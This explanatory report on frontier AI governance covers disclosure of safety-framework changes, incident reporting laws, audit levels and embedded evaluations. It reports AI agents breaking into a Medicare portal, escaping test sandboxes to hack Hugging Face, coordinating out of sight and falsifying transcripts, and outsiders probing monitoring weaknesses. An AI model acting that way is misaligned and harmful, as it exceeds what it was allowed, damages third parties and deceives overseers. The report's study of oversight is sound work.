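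Zhu traced 710 commitments, such as a promise to test models for a certain ability before release, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or how much the company would disclose. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

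Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account tells a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its general type, changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That something changed in this area, without the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

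Companies failed to identify 252 of the 392 changes (64%) under Zhu's strict test, which does not count vague mentions, and 30% under the lenient test, which does. The strict test is closer to what a regulator needs. To check whether a company kept a promise, a regulator has to know what the promise was, and she can't learn that from a sentence saying that the company revised its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. A later version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version of its framework replaced that promise with an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item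 list of changes did not include this one.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments loosened them, by weakening them, removing them or moving them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as strengthening the frameworks, the share of changes that loosened them falls to 48%, so the frameworks did not simply become weaker. More worryingly, companies were less likely to identify the changes that loosened commitments. Under the strict test, they failed to identify 70% of these changes and 52% of those that strengthened a commitment, and the gap ran in this direction in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. Employees who write a list of changes may just be keener to describe what they added.

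Anthropic has published a marked-up copy, or *redline*, for most of its revisions. In the one Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not identify two of them. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, and its written account failed the strict test for 58 of the 86 changes.

The exact percentages should be treated with caution because language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu, who had designed the categories, settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, which is an awkward overlap even without any sign of bias. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their coding closely matched Zhu's on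 which changes were material but matched less well on how clearly companies had announced them. Their strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

The results also depend on what counts as one change. Grouping the changes by section of the document lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Zhu did not compare frameworks with other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. Even at the lowest of these rates, a reader who trusts a company's summary will miss a substantial share of the changes. Zhu has released the texts and codes so that others can check the results.

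Neither California nor the EU requires a full list of changes. SB 53 requires a justification, and the Code requires an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Signatories to the Code must also send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A company could satisfy either requirement with a paragraph about making its safeguards more flexible. Companies failed the strict test for 60% of changes in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but there are too few pairs to tell whether the statute made any difference. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. This would take them little effort, and the AI Office could meanwhile compare the versions it already receives.

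### Does disclosure inform anyone?

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people who call for transparency often confuse seeing a system with knowing how it works. They also pointed out that seeing a problem changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Zhu applies the first point to safety frameworks, since someone can read the whole current version without knowing that a promise in last year's version has been removed.

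Shen and colleagues describe three ways in which laws on disclosing training data fail, all of which also apply to other kinds of disclosure. One of these, which they call the *specification gap*, is that legislators may ask for information that does not serve their purpose. For example, a woman who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her personal data would need to be able to search the training data, but California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish only a general description of it. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it requires companies to publish how they set their danger thresholds but does not specify how strict the thresholds should be.

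The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, because people often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, and it stopped checking random samples. AI companies can also have reason not to comply. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books risks a lawsuit, while the penalty for breaking AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation.

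The remaining problem is the *impact gap*, where accurate information changes neither what companies do nor what the public understands. For instance, a truthful report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons might not help a bank decide whether to trust the model with loan applications.

The main argument for disclosure is that it creates a record others can hold a company to. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argues that regular updates and reports give regulators and courts something to evaluate. California's SB 53 lends this argument some support because it makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer can face a penalty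 if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

This works best for specific promises, such as a named test before release, because words like "appropriate" are as hard to enforce here as in the AI Act. The defence also depends on promises staying in place long enough to matter. Under SB 53 a company can lawfully weaken an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the new version and a reason, so a clear record of changes is almost as important as the framework itself. Still, Zhu could find the missing changes only because companies had published their frameworks.

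### Models in use inside the company

Public reports mostly describe models at release, but some of the greatest risks may arise earlier, while developers use the models to write code, create training data and test other models. SB 53 and the EU Code both mention internal use, and the Code requires model reports to describe how the company has used a model, including to develop or evaluate others. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information companies should give, and they propose four categories of information.

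| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and any large lead over the company's public models |
| Usage | How long models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models, and whether it has tested if a model can fool the monitors |
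| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, and who has access |

The questions about usage seem especially valuable because their answers are concrete and hard for outsiders to get. If models work alone for days and nobody reviews most of their changes to the training process, a mistake could spread far before anyone noticed.

Companies have reasons to object to disclosure. Figures on how much computing power goes to internal models could reveal business plans, and news of a sharp increase might push rivals to speed up. Details of safeguards could help people or models get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, after a delay if necessary. They concede that this would not remove the risk of embarrassment. A company whose models work with little supervision may not want even regulators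 to know, and under SB 53 it still has wide discretion over what a summary contains.

One example suggests that summaries are not enough. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses. Anthropic could not have included these in a summary because it did not know about them.

### When must a company report an incident?

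Incident reports can reveal limits that a developer's tests missed, but only after something has gone wrong. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. All three states set a 24-hour limit for the most urgent cases.

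The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Most failures that would show a model's limits fall well short of this definition.

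The public will learn little even about the incidents that qualify for reporting. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way into Medicare's statistics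 service and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

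OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords. The harm was apparently small, but the breach showed that the agent could get into a government server without a password and run its own commands there, even when given an ordinary research task and no instruction to attack anything.

Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In its 28 September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. The government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach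 exposure* found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them.

At least 29 days passed between OpenAI recording the breach and sending the email on 10 September. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. But the American laws would probably not have required a report, because nobody died or was hurt and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring. Any report would also have gone to officials in California, who would have had no duty to pass it on to Australia. The public learned the detailed timeline because an Australian senator asked for the documents and the government released them in parliament.

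OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email to record the breach. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not shorten this delay or give the company a reason to look for incidents sooner. OpenAI found this breach by reviewing billions of its agents' past test and training runs.

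## What can an outside auditor verify?

Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it, and most public information about frontier models also comes from the companies that build them. An *audit* is an independent check of a company's systems or claims against a stated standard. How much an auditor can verify depends on what the company lets them see and how precise the standard is.

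### Queries, model internals and documents

The provider of the bank's credit model could let an auditor submit applications and read the scores, give her the model itself, or open its files and let her question its engineers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call these black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table applies these categories to the credit model.

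| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send invented applications and change one fact at a time | That certain applicants get a worse score because of, say, their postcode |
| Model internals | Search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, trace an effect through the network, retrain a copy | Rare failures that ordinary tests miss, and abilities that the model does not normally show |
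| Documents and staff | Read the training data, design decisions and internal test results, and ask about them | Where a fault came from, and whether the provider knew about it |

An auditor can learn exactly how a simple enough model scores people by querying it. If the model turns a weighted sum *z* of ten facts into a probability *p*, she can calculate *z* from any score, using *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose an applicant has a 16.8% chance of default, or a *z* of −1.6. The auditor sends the same application with one fewer missed payment and gets 11.9%, or a *z* of −2.0, so each missed payment has a weight of 0.4. She can work out the whole formula from one starting application and ten altered ones. A rival could copy the model in the same way, so the provider has a reason to limit queries.

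Eleven queries would reveal very little about a large neural network, in which the effect of each fact depends on all the others. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove that a failure exists, but proving that none exists requires further assumptions. The results also depend on which applications the auditor thinks of sending. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

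An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, and use it to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. She can also retrain a copy of the model, which matters most for general-purpose models, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety measures. An auditor who could only send queries might conclude from the refusals that the model lacked the ability to comply.

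A model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If an auditor could not tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to that claim. This is better evidence than many answers that look unbiased, though another method of reading the internal values might detect what the first one missed.

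The auditor needs the provider's records and interviews with its staff to find out whether the provider left recent immigrants out of its training data, knew this and sold the model anyway. Querying the model or inspecting its internals would not be enough. Records also save her time, since she can skip the tests the provider has already done well and try others.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because queries produce concrete evidence about it and work for any type of model. But a provider's documents might describe an earlier version. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This is true for a fixed scoring model, but too strong for models that can detect when they are being tested.

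Giving an auditor more evidence can make its reports worse. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write 600 audit reports on passages from AI policies and varied the evidence it received. The auditor model cited about 10 pieces of evidence per report when it had readings from inside a second model, compared with about 4 when it had only notes on the text. But human reviewers rated the reports' grounding in the policy text lower, at 3.25 out of 5 instead of 4.52. Yoo also supplied internal readings that belonged to a different case. In 39 of 60 reports, the auditor model was still largely right about the policy while relying heavily on this irrelevant evidence, and only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Yoo used small models, and the task was to interpret a text, so the scores do not apply to a skilled person testing a credit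 model. But they are a reason for caution when auditors delegate such work to AI, as some already do.

### Checks by the provider itself

Most high-risk AI systems in the EU will never undergo an outside audit. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider alone carries out the conformity assessment for credit scoring and nearly all other uses in Annex III. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, confirms that it designed the system as documented, and signs a declaration that the system conforms.

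Outside bodies have a role in two areas. A provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, needs an assessment by a *notified body* unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to make such assessments. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often include a notified body.

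The Act gives a notified body for biometric systems access in roughly the same order as Casper and colleagues' scheme, except that it starts with the documents. The body reads the documentation, can examine the data sets, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to verify conformity. This order protects trade secrets and is adequate if the provider documents the system honestly and the tests are good, but an auditor who doubts both the documents and the tests would want to examine the model first.

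The bank's credit model gets none of this scrutiny before sale, so any outside check has to come later, from a regulator.

### New York's bias audits and Europe's platform audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool passes 50% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.72. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish the 0.72 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws.

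Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because an employer with a bad result can conclude that the law does not apply to its tool.

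The city did little to detect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints to learn of violations, but the city's hotline misrouted three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools.

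Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission determines who must have an audit. It names the very large online platforms and search engines that the strictest rules cover, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

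The first reports came out in late 2024, many from the big accounting firms. This time the difficulty was that the standard was vague. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and to take reasonable and effective steps against them. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but has no agreed test of whether its recommendation algorithm harms children or whether its response was reasonable. Critics of these audits whom Yoo cites found that a formally correct report can be weak when nobody has specified the criteria, the relevant evidence or the tests for systemic risk.

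New York let employers decide whether to have an audit, though it told auditors exactly what to calculate. The EU specified who must be audited, but auditors have to work out much of what to measure. Either gap can leave the public with very little information, even if every auditor is competent.

### Four levels of assurance

Frontier models are harder to audit than hiring software because an auditor also has to consider the models that developers use only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and some of these organisations would gain business from the proposal.

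An auditor who assesses one product correctly can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe several ways it can happen. The company may run riskier models internally than the one it submits for audit. It may change a model's tools or filters after the audit, much as a bank might move its cut-off the week after an auditor approved its refusal rate. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The company may also protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly.

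The proposal sorts audits into four levels by how many such errors the auditor can rule out and how much she must take on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
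| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, extensive records, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving her | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a way to cheat that the designers of the checks do not know | Several million dollars a year |

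Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

After three weeks of queries, a level 1 auditor might report that she found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. She could not say what a more skilled tester would have found, or whether the company has another system. At level 2, she reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one the company deploys. She can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but only in the areas she samples. Suppose a developer made 300 decisions to release or expand the use of a model, and skipped its own procedure in three. An auditor who examines 30 decisions at random has a 73% chance of missing all three. If the developer can influence which decisions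 she examines, it could ensure that she misses them.

At level 3, the auditor should be able to uncover most deliberate concealment, but current methods are not sufficient for this. She would have to account for the company's computing power closely enough to know that no large training run was missing from the records, which Brundage and colleagues regard as technically difficult today. She would also need automatic monitoring that detects changes to a model, and a much better understanding of model internals than researchers now have. Level 4 is for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an agreement. It would require computer chips that can prove what they have been running, and logging software that mathematicians have verified.

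In January, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. Until then, no audit can rule out that a determined company is hiding something important.

### What the Illinois audit certifies

Illinois requires audits of frontier developers under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

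The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check every year whether the developer met its obligations under the act and assess the internal controls it uses to do so. Those obligations include publishing a safety framework and reporting on each new model. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer has 30 days to publish an overview and a redacted report, which also go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

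The audit's scope is narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California, so an auditor would have no reason to check whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

A more basic objection is that the auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. A framework might bar the company from releasing a model that deceives testers in more than half of trials. A model that deceived them in 40% of trials would pass, and the auditor could truthfully certify that the company followed its framework. A reader who saw only that the developer "passed its safety audit" would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

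Investors find financial audits useful even though the accountant does not vouch that the business is sound, and defenders of compliance audits can point to this comparison. But the accountant applies rules that somebody else wrote. Under SB 315, the legislature chose the topics a framework must cover, and the developer chooses most of what it promises about each. An auditor could object to a missing topic but probably could not object to a weak threshold.

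The audits could make frameworks worse by encouraging vague commitments. A company cannot easily break a promise to run outside tests "where appropriate", so lawyers who expect an audit have a reason to prefer that wording. Developers were already loosening many of their commitments before any audit was due.

The objection is therefore right about adequacy, but the audits would still be useful because they would check whether a company does what it has promised, which outsiders currently have almost no means of doing. An auditor who has to report on every commitment will also find out which ones are too vague to check, and if she is allowed to list them, readers would learn something about the framework's quality. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as their own policies. They concede that nobody has yet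 agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so for now that judgment would depend heavily on the individual auditor.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators debated audits, two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) define an *embedded assessment* as one in which independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get much the same access as employees to its systems, staff and documents. They consider METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, in March 2026, the first.

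METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its employee David Rein, who carried out the test for METR, substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and made staff available to answer questions. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses he found. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. This is an audit result in the full sense, because an outsider checked a public claim against evidence the public cannot see.

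The access seems to have been decisive in finding the weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Still, one person examined only part of one company's safeguards, and METR's public account describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix anything.

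The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environments, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could and could not do during six days at OpenAI.

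| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data | Any way to query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not query either |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data, and exact times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct |
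| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | A look at OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Scope | Seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why | The safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | The right to publish other non-public information without OpenAI's agreement |

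The investigators could establish a good deal about the agents' behaviour, and their method for checking the records is worth copying. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and on the third visit received 1,196 found by a simple search. They then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check's one weakness is that OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

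The investigation was originally planned to last two days. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If they had stopped after two days, the report would have had serious gaps, and readers would have had no sign of them.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all of the evidence came from 7 July onwards, although agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. For everything outside those dates, readers depend on OpenAI's own 37-page report, which it released on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators verified what the agents did in one week, but the seven questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate before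 that week or are adequate now.

Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts that long in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. An auditor of the bank's credit model can assume that the model has not edited its own log, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts.

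The incident also confirms the warning about auditing only a company's products. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an auditor could have reported accurately on every public OpenAI model without examining this one.

Access has since widened. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive promised ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial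 control. The executives' promises have not yet been fulfilled, and a company that volunteers for an assessment can end it.

### Who checks the auditors?

An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. Donations fund METR, and in August it reported funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. It therefore has no paying client to please, but it still needs to be invited back.

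Few auditors could work on these terms at the scale Illinois will need, so developers will probably pay for most audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose and pay their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. Making the fee independent of the result helps only a little, because the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are few frontier developers, and a firm whose only clients were five of them, paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find other ways to fund audits, and they would bar developers from paying for audits at level 3.

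Personal ties are just as hard to avoid. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. A stricter rule might leave too few auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer. The United States has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

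Confidentiality also affects how far the public can trust a published audit. Developers have sound reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers find it. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text noted it, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. Charnock and colleagues observe that a broader METR report on several developers was less clear, because it did not mark every place where context had been removed.

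Auditors can leak a developer's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce this risk by working in the developer's offices on the developer's computers. They can also run tests inside secured hardware that hides the test from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

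Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This non-profit body would write auditing standards subject to government approval, inspect audits, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. It might have noticed that nearly every hiring audit in New York came out above 0.8. But it could not fix a law that lets employers decide whether they need an audit. It would also need staff with the same rare skills as the auditors it inspected.

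That shortage may limit outside audits more than anything else does. The three embedded assessments of 2026 involved one, three and two evaluators. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who move into developers' offices will have less time to test models before release. From 2028, Illinois will need enough qualified people to examine every large frontier developer each year, and any state that copies its law will be hiring from the same small group.

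## What can a regulator do when a system's limits are unknown?

A regulator that waits for enough auditors, or for tests that models cannot detect, may wait for years while companies keep using their systems. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, calls this an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm if governments wait.

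A regulator can estimate the harm from either allowing or banning the bank's credit model while it is studied. In the test on 10,000 past borrowers, the model would have refused 700 defaulters and 900 good customers. If the bank's 5,000 yearly applicants are similar, letting the model run during a year of study would lead to about 450 mistaken refusals. Banning it for that year would lead to about 350 extra defaults, unless the bank has another way to choose borrowers. The bank can also undo some of the damage by reconsidering people it wrongly refused. Nobody can make such estimates for a frontier model, and some of the harm it might do, such as deaths after an attack on a hospital's network, would be permanent.

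The regulator has at least five options.

| Option | What the regulator must know | Who mainly pays for what nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only readable models | Which decisions matter enough, and what counts as readable | The firm, and people a more accurate model would have accepted |
| Confine the system to tested uses | Which conditions affect performance, and whether the restrictions hold | The firm, and people outside the tested conditions |
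| Require proof of safety before release | How much proof is enough | The developer, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Make the firm pay for harm | Little in advance, though a court must later decide what probably happened | The firm, if the law covers the harm and the firm can pay |
| Gather evidence first | What to ask for and how to check the answers | The public, until the regulator acts |

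### Readable models only

If black boxes are banned for a decision, the regulator does not have to find out how they work. France's Constitutional Council took a version of this position in 2018, when it held that a public agency may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The agency must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled that person's case.

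Rudin argues that readable models can usually match unreadable ones on this kind of data. She has suggested a milder rule, which would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would make companies that introduce a black box report how accurate readable models are at the same task. That would cost a lender little, and the regulator would learn case by case how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model. But a company with a black box to sell has no reason to build a good readable rival.

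Requiring lenders to use interpretable models may make their decisions less accurate. Some people whom a less accurate model refuses would have repaid, so a rule meant to protect applicants can also deny some of them a loan. Regulators can hardly impose this requirement on frontier models, since nobody has an interpretable substitute. A government could still keep frontier models out of particular decisions, such as sentencing.

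### Confining a system to tested uses

A narrow intended purpose for the credit model, such as small loans while unemployment stays low, protects applicants only against changes that someone anticipated and specified. To detect other changes, the bank can compare each month's applications with the test data and suspend automatic scoring when they differ substantially.

Confining the system to tested conditions adds little work for the bank. If a tenth of its applicants fell outside those conditions and each file took a clerk an hour, the work would come to 500 hours a year, less than a third of one full-time job. But recent immigrants would be heavily represented in those files, and a bank might stop lending to them to avoid the work. The regulator would have to watch for that as well.

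To restrict a frontier model, a regulator has to know whether the restrictions would hold, which depends on the model's limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environments where they were taking a hacking test. A developer also cannot confine a model once people can download its weights, though a regulator can still restrict how a bank uses it.

### Proof before release

Under a *licensing* system, a developer may not release a product until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. Regulators license medicines this way, but they and drug companies broadly agree on what makes a good clinical trial. No equivalent standard exists for general-purpose models, so many proposals turn to the safety case, a developer's structured argument that its system is acceptably safe.

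Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to identify the hazards of its installation, argue that it has controlled them, and get the regulator to accept the argument. This approach suits an industry in which the firm knows much more than the regulator.

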